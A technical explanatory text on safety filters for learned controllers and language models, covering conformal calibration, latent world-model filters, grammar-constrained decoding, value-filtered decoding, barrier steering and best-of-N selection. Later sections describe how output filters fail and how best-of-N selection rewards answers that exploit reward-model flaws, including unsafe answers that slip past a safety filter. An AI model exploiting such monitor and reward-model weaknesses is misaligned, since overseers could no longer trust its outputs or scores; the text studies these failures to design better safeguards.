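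Suppose the safe policy takes a bold action 20 per cent of the time and a cautious one otherwise, while the new policy takes the bold action 80 per cent of the time. The bold action breaks the constraint in 12 per cent of cases and the cautious one never does.

| β | Share of bold actions | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 80% | 9.6% |

With a limit of 6 per cent, the right choice is β = 1. The system can apply it by sampling actions from the new policy, keeping every cautious action and a quarter of the bold ones, and sampling again after each rejection.

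In practice nobody knows the 12 per cent. The method estimates the risk for each β by reweighting recorded outcomes, with an allowance for the unseen next case. It raises β step by step and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit. The guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, M − α)ε

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, relative to its size, when one recorded case is replaced. With α = 5 per cent, M = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9 per cent.

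This too is an average, over situations and over calibration data. It requires a starting policy whose risk is already within the limit and situations that keep coming from the same distribution. The second requirement is hard to meet in driving, where each action affects the next situation. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments.

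Adaptive conformal inference recalibrates during operation, so it needs no assumptions about the data. It widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it to adjust the threshold for switching to a fallback policy. If the target miss rate is α and the step size is λ, the actual rate over T steps differs from α by at most (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT). With α = 20 per cent and λ = 0.05, this is 17/T. Over 100 steps, the bound therefore allows up to 37 misses, which could all occur just before a collision.

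### From error per step to risk per run

Suppose the base policy proposes an unsafe action in 1 per cent of steps and the filter misses one in ten of those. The system then fails in 0.1 per cent of steps. If the steps are independent, about 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs fail, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To keep the risk per run at 1 per cent, the failure rate per step would have to be about 0.001 per cent, a hundred times lower.

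If errors are not independent across steps, the same 0.1 per cent error rate per step is consistent with very different failure rates per run. If a dirty lens spoils every step of one run in 1,000, only 0.1 per cent of runs fail. If every 1,000-step run contains exactly one bad step, all of them fail.

Scoring each run by its worst error, as above, avoids the conversion but takes many runs. A useful bound of 1 per cent needs at least 99 runs, and a bound of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999.

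### Simulating the fallback policy

A positive safety value is a prediction that some policy can keep the system safe. The filter's own fallback policy may fail to do so, particularly if it was also learned. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) points out that the learned value may differ from the safety that the learned policy achieves.

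A team can test a learned certificate before deployment by running the fallback policy from randomly drawn states that the network rates as safe. If 300 runs produce no failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the policy fails from fewer than 1 per cent of those states. During operation, model predictive shielding repeats the test in simulation for the current state. This prevents an unsafe action from being accepted because the network overestimated its safety, but an error in the simulation can still lead to one being accepted.

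Simulation can also miss the worst disturbance. The certificate of So and colleagues relies on a second learned policy to find the disturbance that causes a failure with the least effort. If that policy fails to find an easier one, the certificate overstates how safe the state is.

### Filters inside a learned world model

For a robot that works from camera images, engineers often have to learn the simulator too. This learned simulator, called a world model, has an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and a network that predicts the next latent state for each action. A classifier marks some latent states as failures. Engineers then train the safety value on trajectories that the world model generates, which avoids real crashes.

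The predictions can go wrong where the training data has gaps. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a path into that region, the car suddenly appeared somewhere safe. A value function trained on such predictions learns that the path is harmless. Checking whether the predicted latent state looks familiar does not help, because it does. Seo and colleagues therefore measure how reliable each predicted step is:

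1. Train several networks on the same data to predict the next latent state.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree, and subtract the randomness that each network itself expects. This separates lack of knowledge from ordinary noise.
3. Choose a threshold by conformal calibration on familiar runs.
4. Count every step above the threshold as a failure when training the value and the fallback policy, so that the fallback also avoids unfamiliar states.

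The calibration limits false alarms on familiar runs. It gives no guarantee about the share of unfamiliar steps that the filter catches.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, some safe and some unsafe, and each filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions.

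| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Disagreement with noise subtracted | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Total disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty estimate reduced failures by a third compared with the plain world-model filter, but one run in five still failed. The filter prevented slightly more failures when it did not subtract the noise, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

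Networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement between the networks hardly changed, and the car crashed. Their method instead compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. The filter then takes the lowest safety value within a radius that grows with recent errors.

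The method was tested on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, by replaying recorded throws. When the images arrived late, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing throws as this method did. The method needs about 40 milliseconds per decision instead of 18, which is within the robot's limit of 67. It can only react to errors that have already appeared, so it can't prevent an accident caused by the first error.

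None of these methods can recover information that the sensors or the encoder have lost. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before it overheated. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with a camera alone, but always succeeded when the robot also had an infrared camera.

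The camera had looked adequate because a classifier using its images labelled 87 per cent of cases correctly. But most cases were safe, and when safe and unsafe cases were weighted equally, accuracy was only 63 per cent. Anyone assessing a filter should therefore ask for the error rate on unsafe cases separately.

### When the filter and the policy fail together

A safety filter helps most when it is right and the policy is wrong. If both use the same camera, map or encoder, one fault can cause both to fail at once. Safety engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify shared representations and shared data as sources of such failures in *Towards Safe World Models*.

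Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action in 1 per cent of situations and the filter misses 1 per cent of unsafe actions. If the errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through in 0.01 per cent of situations. Now suppose half of the policy's errors come from glare on a camera that the filter also uses, and the filter misses all of those. The rate becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 per cent, about fifty times higher. Cutting the filter's miss rate tenfold in every other situation would lower the rate only to 0.5005 per cent.

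Designers can separate the two at several levels.

| What the filter has of its own | What it may still share with the policy |
|---|---|
| A value function | Camera, encoder and training data |
| An encoder trained on safety labels | Camera and training data |
| A sensor, such as radar | Map, clock and power supply |

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, keep the learned model out of the safety decision. The model ranks candidate actions, while a fixed check based on the robot's geometry and braking distance removes the inadmissible ones. A wrong prediction can then change only which admissible action the robot takes. But the check needs an estimate of free space from a sensor, so a blind spot in the sensor can cause the check to admit an unsafe action.

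A second, independent sensor adds expense, weight, power use and maintenance. It also adds false alarms if the filter intervenes when either sensor raises an alarm. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of steps, the filter intervenes unnecessarily in almost 2 per cent. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but a single blinded sensor could then suppress a real alarm.

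To measure how far the policy and the filter fail together, a team can introduce faults such as covering the lens, delaying the images or shifting the map. With each fault present, the team records how often the policy proposes an unsafe action and how often an unsafe action gets past the filter. In separate tests without the fault, it records how often the filter misses an unsafe action. If the rate at which unsafe actions get through with the fault present is well above the product of the other two rates, the fault affects the filter as well as the policy, and the filter needs a source of information that the fault does not affect.

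## Filtering a language model's output token by token

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, so a filter can remove unacceptable tokens before the model chooses, as a pre-shield removes unsafe actions. A program can check a partial text exactly against some rules, such as "the output must be valid JSON" (a common data format), but for others, such as "the answer must not help anyone commit a crime", the filter has to rely on a learned estimate. In both cases it helps to know the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule.

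### Masking with a grammar

A grammar defines which texts are well formed. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces it by repeating three steps for every token:

1. Update a parser, a program that tracks where the text so far stands in the grammar.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, check whether the text with that token added could still be the beginning of a valid text.
3. Mask every other token and rescale the remaining probabilities.

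The model can end the text only where the grammar allows it.

The second step is difficult because tokens rarely match the grammar's symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small language for bit operations, in which the model may write the operator "bvand" as several tokens. After "(bv", the parser does not yet have a complete operator, so the filter must also track individual characters to determine that only "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor" remain possible.

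Most tools prepare tables in advance to save time at each step. This preparation is wasteful if the grammar changes with each request, so *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) shortens it. For fixed grammars, filtering now adds little time during decoding. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unfiltered decoding for Java, Go, Python and JSON.

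Any text the model finishes is certain to satisfy the grammar, however poor the model is. But the grammar constrains only the text's form, so a well-formed database query can still delete the wrong table.

### How masking distorts the output

Suppose a model starts its text with token a with probability 0.9 and with token b with probability 0.1. Of the texts that start with a, 10 per cent are valid, and all the texts that start with b are valid. Of 1,000 unfiltered texts, 90 are valid and start with a, and 100 are valid and start with b. So 47 per cent of the valid texts start with a.

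With masking, 90 per cent of the texts start with "a", because both first tokens can lead to a valid text and the filter leaves their probabilities unchanged. The filter then forces all 900 texts that start with "a" into continuations that the model would have chosen only one time in ten. The results are valid, but they are often not what the model would have written if it had been conditioned on producing a valid text from the start.

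Özgü and colleagues give an example with an even larger distortion. A grammar allows the string 00000 and all 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. If the model assigns every five-digit string of zeros and ones the same probability, 00000 should appear in 1 of 17 outputs on average. With masking it appears in half of them, because the first digit is 0 half the time and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0.

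The correct probability of a token is proportional to

(the model's probability for the token) × (the probability that the text will end up valid after it)

For a, this product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and for b it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which normalize to 47 and 53 per cent. Masking replaces the second factor, the chance of a valid ending, with 1 wherever it is above zero. It is therefore exact when all allowed tokens have the same chance of a valid ending, and least accurate when those chances differ widely.

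A team can measure the distortion on its own system by logging, at each step, the total probability of the allowed tokens before the filter rescales them. Masking inflates a text's probability by dividing it by the product of these totals, so weighting each text by its product corrects the distortion. If the filter rules out all the invalid continuations of *a* at the second token, the product is 0.1 for texts that start with *a* and 1 for the others. In a sample of 900 texts that start with *a* and 100 that don't, these weights restore the correct share for *a*, 47 per cent.

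Masking does not make any valid text less likely, as long as the monitor never blocks a text that could still end validly. *ChopChop* (2025), which extends the method from grammars to rules about meaning, proves this for sampling from the k most likely tokens (top-k) and from the smallest group of tokens with a given total probability (top-p). So the filter is permissive in the sense used for control systems, but it still changes how often each valid text appears.

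### Dead ends

A dead end is a partial text that the model can no longer finish acceptably. An exact grammar check should prevent dead ends, because it only passes partial texts that have a valid ending, but they can still occur when the system also limits the length of the output, as most do. Suppose the limit is ten tokens and the model has opened six brackets. The grammar still allows a valid ending, but that ending needs six closing brackets and only four tokens remain.

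As with the car's braking distance, the filter must look ahead. It must count the tokens in the shortest valid ending and allow an opening bracket only if enough tokens would remain to write that ending. Otherwise the text is cut off, and the next program will probably fail to read it.

Without a length limit, the text may never end. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that keeps opening brackets without producing a complete text. If one bracket is open, and at each step the model opens another with probability 0.6 or closes one with probability 0.4, the chance that it ever closes them all is 0.4/0.6, or two in three. In the remaining third of cases, the text goes on forever even though every token is valid.

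### Repairs that look ahead

The simplest way to get the correct distribution is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid texts. In the example with a and b, this takes about five attempts per valid text. Parys and colleagues note that in many structured domains fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeed, so a valid text takes more than 100 attempts on average, and no number of attempts guarantees one.

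*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) proposed a compromise, ASAp, which starts out as masking. Each time the sampler reaches an invalid continuation, it records that continuation and lowers the probability of the tokens that led there. Over many samples the output approaches the correct distribution, but the early samples are nearly as distorted as with masking. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2025), Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues point out that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, which is slow when there are many different errors. Their method accepts some distortion in return for less resampling.

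Other methods work on a set of texts at once or revise finished ones. According to *TreeCoder* (2025), sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial texts and periodically resamples it, which runs well on graphics processors but uses more memory. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly rewrites a complete text from some point on. Both approach the correct distribution in the limit, but neither provides a way to tell when it is close enough.

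The method of Parys and colleagues, CARS, is exact from the first sample:

1. Let the model write a text, with no mask at first.
2. At every position in that text, record all the tokens that the grammar would have forbidden there, including those the model did not choose.
3. Subtract the probability of these dead branches from the tokens that lead to them.
4. Return the text if it is valid. Either way, draw the next one from the adjusted probabilities.

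Step 2 makes later samples less likely to be rejected. In the paper's small example, a grammar for sums such as 1+0+1, the model writes the invalid text 0++. Recording only this failure removes about 9 per cent of the model's total probability from later draws, while recording the forbidden neighbours as well removes more than 60 per cent. In tests that generated input files for a database program, a sampler that recorded only its failures still rejected over 99 per cent of texts after 1,000 samples in some cases, while CARS rejected between 70 and 95 per cent after 100. CARS is still wasteful for a single answer, but it is more useful when someone needs many different valid texts for the same prompt, as in software testing.

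Özgü and colleagues instead learn the missing factor in advance. They sample 1,000 texts from the model without a filter and label each one by whether it parses. They then train a small statistical model to predict this label from the parser's state, the characters of the unfinished symbol and the candidate token. During decoding, the filter multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the prediction. A wrong prediction can distort the output but cannot make it invalid, because the mask still applies.

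They compared the methods on 14 grammars for bit operations using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if the two are the same.

| Method | Average divergence from the correct distribution | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 3.0 s |
| ASAp, stopped after 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.6 s |
| Masking with learned correction | 0.038 | 2.5 s |

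The corrected version was slightly faster than plain masking, probably because it avoids choices that force long endings. ASAp did worse than masking because 100 samples were too few. The learned correction was less reliable on four database queries, and for one of them plain masking came closest. The learned correction also needs refitting for each grammar and language model, which takes minutes.

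For a single answer in a fixed format, masking with a length check is usually enough. The learned correction is worth adding if, according to the log, the mask often removes most of the probability. Another option is to train the model with the mask in place, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does.

### The safety value of a partial text

The factor that Özgü and colleagues estimate also works for rules that no grammar can express, if a judge replaces the parser. The safety value V of a partial text is the probability that the finished text will be safe if the base policy writes the rest. A finished text has a value of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. The value of a partial text is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the base policy's probabilities for those tokens.

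Suppose the base policy has three possible next tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which lead to states with values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The value of the current state is then 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67.

In control theory, the safety value measures the best outcome that can still be secured, whereas here it measures how likely the base policy is to continue the text safely. A text with a value of 0.2 may still be easy to make safe, for instance by continuing with a refusal. Without intervention, one in ten continuations of a text with a value of 0.9 will be unsafe.

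### Reweighting or a threshold

A filter can either shift probability towards tokens with higher values or remove tokens whose value is below a threshold c.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Base policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Reweighting, λ = 2 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Threshold, c = 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.79 |

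Reweighting multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV) and divides by the sum. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that this optimally balances high expected reward against small KL divergence from the base policy at each step, with a larger λ giving more weight to reward. In the table, reweighting reaches almost the same average value as the threshold with less than half the divergence (0.10 against 0.22).

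The theorem concerns the average reward at each token and assumes that V is exact. It does not guarantee that the finished text will be safe. The third token leads to an unsafe text four times in five, and the model still picks it 7 per cent of the time. Reweighting also alters harmless choices. Under the base policy, the probabilities of the first and second tokens are in a ratio of 5 to 3. The threshold keeps that ratio, but reweighting changes it to 3 to 1.

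Mudgal and colleagues train a second network, the prefix scorer, to estimate V, and describe two ways to do it. The first generates complete texts with the base policy and uses each text's final reward as the target for every partial text within it. The second uses the average of the scorer's estimates for the possible next tokens as the target. The second method can use texts written by another model or a person, but it needs the base policy's probabilities at each step. The scorer can also compare blocks of several tokens, which is a middle ground between filtering single tokens and selecting among complete answers.

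A threshold is more robust to errors in the estimate when most tokens are clearly good or clearly bad, while gentle reweighting is more robust when many are borderline. With a threshold of 0.5, an error of 0.05 changes nothing in the table, since no value is that close to 0.5. But if the second token had a value of 0.52, the same error could remove it and move 37.5 per cent of the probability to the first token. Under reweighting with λ = 2, an error of 0.05 can never move more than about 5 per cent. This limit grows with λ and with the size of the error, and is 46 per cent for λ = 10 and an error of 0.1.

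### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, develop the threshold rule into a complete method. Their aim is to leave a text alone if it would have been safe anyway. For each token, the filter works as follows:

1. Draw a token from the base policy and estimate the value of the text with that token added.
2. If the estimate is at least c, keep the token.
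3. If not, draw up to K − 1 more candidates (39 in the main experiments) and keep the first that passes.
4. If none passes, use the candidate with the highest estimate.
5. Continue until the text ends.

Apart from step 4, this gives the same probabilities as masking every token below the threshold, but the filter scores only the candidates it draws, which is usually one token.

#### The safety floor

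Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact and an acceptable token always exists, the filtered text has a probability of at least c of ending safely from every point it reaches. It is also at least as likely to end safely as unfiltered text from the same point, because removing the options with the lowest values cannot lower the average. In the table, the average rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

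Exact values would guarantee more than this floor. A text's value is an average of its values after each possible next token, so a text with a value of at least c always has some next token that keeps its value at or above c. These texts form a safe set, and a filter that stays within it ends with a text whose value is at least c. Since a finished text has a value of 0 or 1, that text must be safe. When the method fails in practice, the cause is therefore an error in the estimates, too few candidates, or a prompt for which no acceptable first token exists.

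#### The bound on unnecessary interventions

An unnecessary intervention happens when a text would have ended safely but its value drops below c on the way. Suppose 840 of 1,000 unfiltered texts are safe, 160 are unsafe, and c = 0.2. Follow each text to the point where its value first falls below 0.2. From there, fewer than one in five ends safely, so for every safe text that the filter interrupts there are at least four unsafe ones. Only 160 unsafe texts exist, so it can interrupt at most 40 safe ones, or 4.8 per cent of 840. In general, the share of safe texts that the filter interrupts is at most

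c/(1 − c) × (share of unsafe texts)/(share of safe texts)

With c = 0.5 the bound is 19 per cent. If half of all texts were unsafe, the bound would be 100 per cent, which would rule nothing out.

Einbinder and colleagues reach the same result with Ville's inequality, a theorem from probability. They divide the probability of the text so far among unsafe texts by its probability among safe ones. For texts that end safely, this ratio starts at 1 and its average stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1/L chance of ever reaching L. In the example, the value can fall below 0.2 only if the ratio exceeds 21, so the chance of this happening to a text that ends safely is at most 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

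#### Calibrating the threshold

The bound requires the exact value, which is unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c by conformal calibration. They collect safe texts that the base policy generated and that were not used in training, and record the lowest value estimate along each. With 99 such texts and a target of α = 5 per cent, c is the fifth-lowest of these estimates. The estimate for a new safe text then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below c, if the new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts.

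This guarantee holds for any estimator, however bad. An estimator that produced random numbers would also interrupt only 5 per cent of safe texts, but it would catch hardly any unsafe ones. The guarantee limits only how often the filter interrupts safe texts, so only experiments can show how many unsafe texts it catches.

#### Results

The estimator is a small network that takes as input the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text. It was trained on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 sampled answers per prompt. The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. On this dataset, 84 per cent of the base policy's answers were harmless.

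| Permitted share of safe texts interrupted (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Answers unchanged | Answers that needed the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 68% |

The harmlessness figures have standard errors of one to three percentage points. At α = 5 per cent, the filter changed one answer in six and made no measurable difference to safety. The improvement from 84 to 93.5 per cent came at α = 45 per cent, where the filter changed more than half of all answers. So, at least with this estimator, the filter could not clearly improve safety while strictly limiting unnecessary interventions.

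Reweighting and the two other methods in the comparison interfered more than the filter, changing every answer. With reweighting at roughly matched strength, 90.5 per cent of answers on HH-RLHF were harmless. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, 93.5 per cent of answers were harmless with the filter and 79.5 per cent with reweighting, compared with a baseline of 76 per cent, although the filter was running at α = 85 per cent there. The filter had no advantage in the trade-off between helpfulness and safety on that dataset. The helpfulness scores count a refusal to help with a crime as unhelpful, so part of the decline is intended.

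Filtering can also make individual answers less safe. In one example, the base policy declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, while the filtered policy began to describe the ingredients. A filter using exact values would have stopped this text before it ended, so the estimator must have overestimated its value.

Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled the training answers as safe or unsafe and also graded the final results. The researchers agreed with its judgements on 91 per cent of a sample of 280 answers. If it misses some type of harmful answer, the estimator will learn to miss it too, and the 93.5 per cent figure will not reflect the error. People, or at least an unrelated model, should therefore grade a sample of the filtered answers.

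#### When every candidate fails

The fallback in step 4 picks the least bad candidate, which is by definition below the threshold, so the safety floor no longer applies. The fallback was rare at moderate settings but occurred in two thirds of HH-RLHF answers at α = 85 per cent. Drawing 80 candidates instead of 10 made no clear difference to safety, which suggests that the base policy has few good continuations at the points where the fallback occurs.

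A designer can replace this step with a stronger one, such as giving a prepared refusal or going back to an earlier point in the text. The system can only go back over tokens the user has not yet seen, so a system that streams text has to hold back the last few. A refusal must make sense after the text already on the screen, and it leaves that text in place, even if it is the first half of a recipe for poison.

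### Barriers on text and on hidden states

Methods such as CBF-LLM apply to text the barrier condition for continuous systems, which limits how fast a margin may shrink. A classifier gives the text so far a score h, which is positive if the text is acceptable, and the filter allows only tokens that keep the next score at or above (1 − γ)h. If h = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the next score must be at least 0.2, so the filter allows a token that lowers the score to 0.25 but rejects one that lowers it to 0.05, even though the text would still be acceptable.

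If every token meets the condition, the classifier's score stays positive. This guarantee covers only the score, and it assumes that some token always meets the condition. The assumption holds for the safety value, because some next token is always at least as good as the average. But an ordinary classifier scores only the text so far, and every continuation of a harmless-looking opening may lower its score. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, also object to the amount of computation this approach requires, because it solves a constrained optimization problem during decoding.

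Their own method, BarrierSteer, leaves the choice of token alone and changes the hidden state from which the model computes it:

1. Take answers that people or a classifier have labelled safe or unsafe, run them through the model and store the hidden state at each token.
2. Train one or more networks so that all of them give positive scores to states from safe answers, and at least one gives a negative score to each state from an unsafe answer.
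3. During generation, check the scores at every token. If one is negative, find the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition, and let the model continue from the corrected state.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the barrier is 1 minus the first. The state moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (1.1, 0.5), so the barrier falls to −0.1. With the condition's parameter α set to 1, the first number must be at least 0.1 below its previous value of 0.8, while the second can stay at 0.5. The corrected state is (0.7, 0.5). With α = 3 it would be (0.5, 0.5), a stronger correction that is more likely to damage the answer.

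With one or two barriers, a formula gives the correction, so the filter needs no solver. Tran and colleagues merge larger numbers of barriers into one smooth function that is never higher than the lowest of them, so the filter errs towards caution. If two barriers are both at 0.05 and the smoothing parameter is 10, the merged barrier is about −0.02, and the filter intervenes although neither limit is broken. In tests with four families of models and ten kinds of attack, attacks succeeded much less often with the method, and its corrections were 58 to 79 times faster than those of the closest earlier method.

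Barrier theory guarantees that the condition keeps a system inside the set where the learned scores are positive, if the scores are smooth and the correction can steer the hidden state directly over one small step. A language model, however, takes a large step with every token, and what it writes next depends on layers and random draws outside the calculation. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee also depends on whether the learned barrier captures the intended meaning of safety. This is doubtful in places because the labels treat every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including a polite first sentence that a safe answer might share.

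### What "almost surely safe" means

The strongest claim in this area concerns InferenceGuard, a method by Ji and colleagues that enforces a safety budget for each answer. A cost model assigns each token a cost of zero or more. If the budget is 10 and the costs so far total 9, the costs of the remaining tokens must total less than 1. In the theory, the penalty for using up the budget is infinite.

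The proof depends on this penalty, because the expected total cost would be infinite if even one answer in a million used up the budget. A policy with a finite expected cost must therefore stay within the budget with probability one, which is what "almost surely" means. Costs must not be negative, since harmless sentences could otherwise offset a harmful one.

The theorem is about an optimal policy for this problem and assumes that one exists with a finite expected cost, so there must be some way to answer within the budget. It also assumes that costs and transitions are mathematically well behaved, and that the method's hidden states contain everything needed to predict future costs. "Safe" means that the cost model's total stays within the budget, so a harmful sentence counts as safe if the cost model gives it a cost of zero.

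A program cannot use an infinite penalty, and a finite one changes the result. Suppose the penalty is 1,000. One policy never exceeds the budget and has an average task cost of 5. Another has an average task cost of 3 but exceeds the budget once in 1,000 answers. With the penalty included, the second policy has an expected cost of about 4, so the optimization selects it. The theorem covers the limit in which the penalty grows without bound.

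The program also samples several blocks of tokens from the base policy, scores them and continues from the best, rather than computing the optimal policy. When the cost model can score only complete answers, a trained network predicts the probability that some budget will remain at the end, and a block counts as safe if that probability is above one half. If no block counts as safe, the program samples again, excluding at each position the tokens that appeared there in the failed blocks. Working in blocks matters because a method that commits to one token at a time cannot recover once the budget is gone.

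In tests with a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04 per cent of answers within the limit for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100 per cent for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained for safety. The theorem's ideal policy would almost never exceed the limit, but about one in eleven of Alpaca-7B's answers did. The tests used ordinary prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and Ji and colleagues leave testing against deliberate attacks to later work.

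ARGS, one of the competing methods, stayed within the budget mainly by giving very short answers, which scored poorly for helpfulness. Evaluations of such filters should therefore report the length and helpfulness of the answers alongside the share that stayed within the budget.

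## Correcting whole answers and the actions of language-model agents

A token-level filter has to judge an answer before the model has finished it. If the user can wait, a system can let the model write several complete answers and choose one of them. Engineers call this best-of-N selection:

1. Draw N answers to the same prompt independently from the base policy.
2. Score each answer with a reward model, a network trained to predict how good people would find it.
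3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The reward model scores complete answers, so the system doesn't have to estimate how a partial answer will end. But it must generate N answers instead of one, and the user sees nothing until all of them are finished.

### Why more candidates can give a worse answer

A score is an estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so overpays.

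Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that the top 5 per cent exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worthless. The average quality of the selected answer is then N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1).

| Candidates (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

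With up to four candidates, the reward model does more good than harm. With 50, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one candidate is worthless, and the reward model always gives a worthless candidate the highest score if there is one.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that under common conditions this curve changes direction at most once. Average quality may only rise, only fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. A team that has measured a clear rise and fall therefore does not need to look for a second peak at a larger N.

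In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured such curves on problems with known answers. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and a reward model chose one. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, with and without the penalty the paper proposes for unusual answers.

| Problems | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
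|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The reward model gave higher scores to long answers that looked careful. In one laundry problem, it gave one of its highest scores to a solution with numbered steps that halved the wrong quantity and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100.

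### Limiting the optimization

The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak, the N at which another candidate would bring no further gain on average. HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, calculates this N from a set of answers that have both a reward-model score and a trusted grade, which may come from a slower and better model. A team using it needs the trusted grades only once, but should repeat the calibration if the base policy or the type of prompt changes.

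A system can also choose less greedily with soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If two answers score 2 and 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time when λ = 1, and almost always when λ is very large. Khalaf and colleagues simulated a reward model whose scores were wrong only for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N at the best λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

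To compute the penalty in the table, Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so the system subtracts the prediction error, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the score. The penalty moved the faulty laundry solution from near the top of 1,000 answers to 996th place.

Enlarging the small network made its feature predictions about twice as accurate but led to slightly worse choices, because it then predicted the features well even for unusual answers. On BBH-Hard, where the reward model was misleading, the penalty worked best by itself. All these tests measured correctness. The penalty is a weaker guide to safety, because a harmful answer can look ordinary.

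### When a safety filter comes before the ranking

Many systems discard the answers that a safety model rejects, then return the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that when the reward model overrates the few unsafe answers that the safety model misses, sampling more answers makes the system more likely to return an unsafe one.

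If 1 per cent of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the chance of returning one of them from N candidates is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 63 per cent for N = 100 and 99 per cent for N = 500. If a more accurate filter cuts the share to 0.1 per cent, the chance still reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 candidates.

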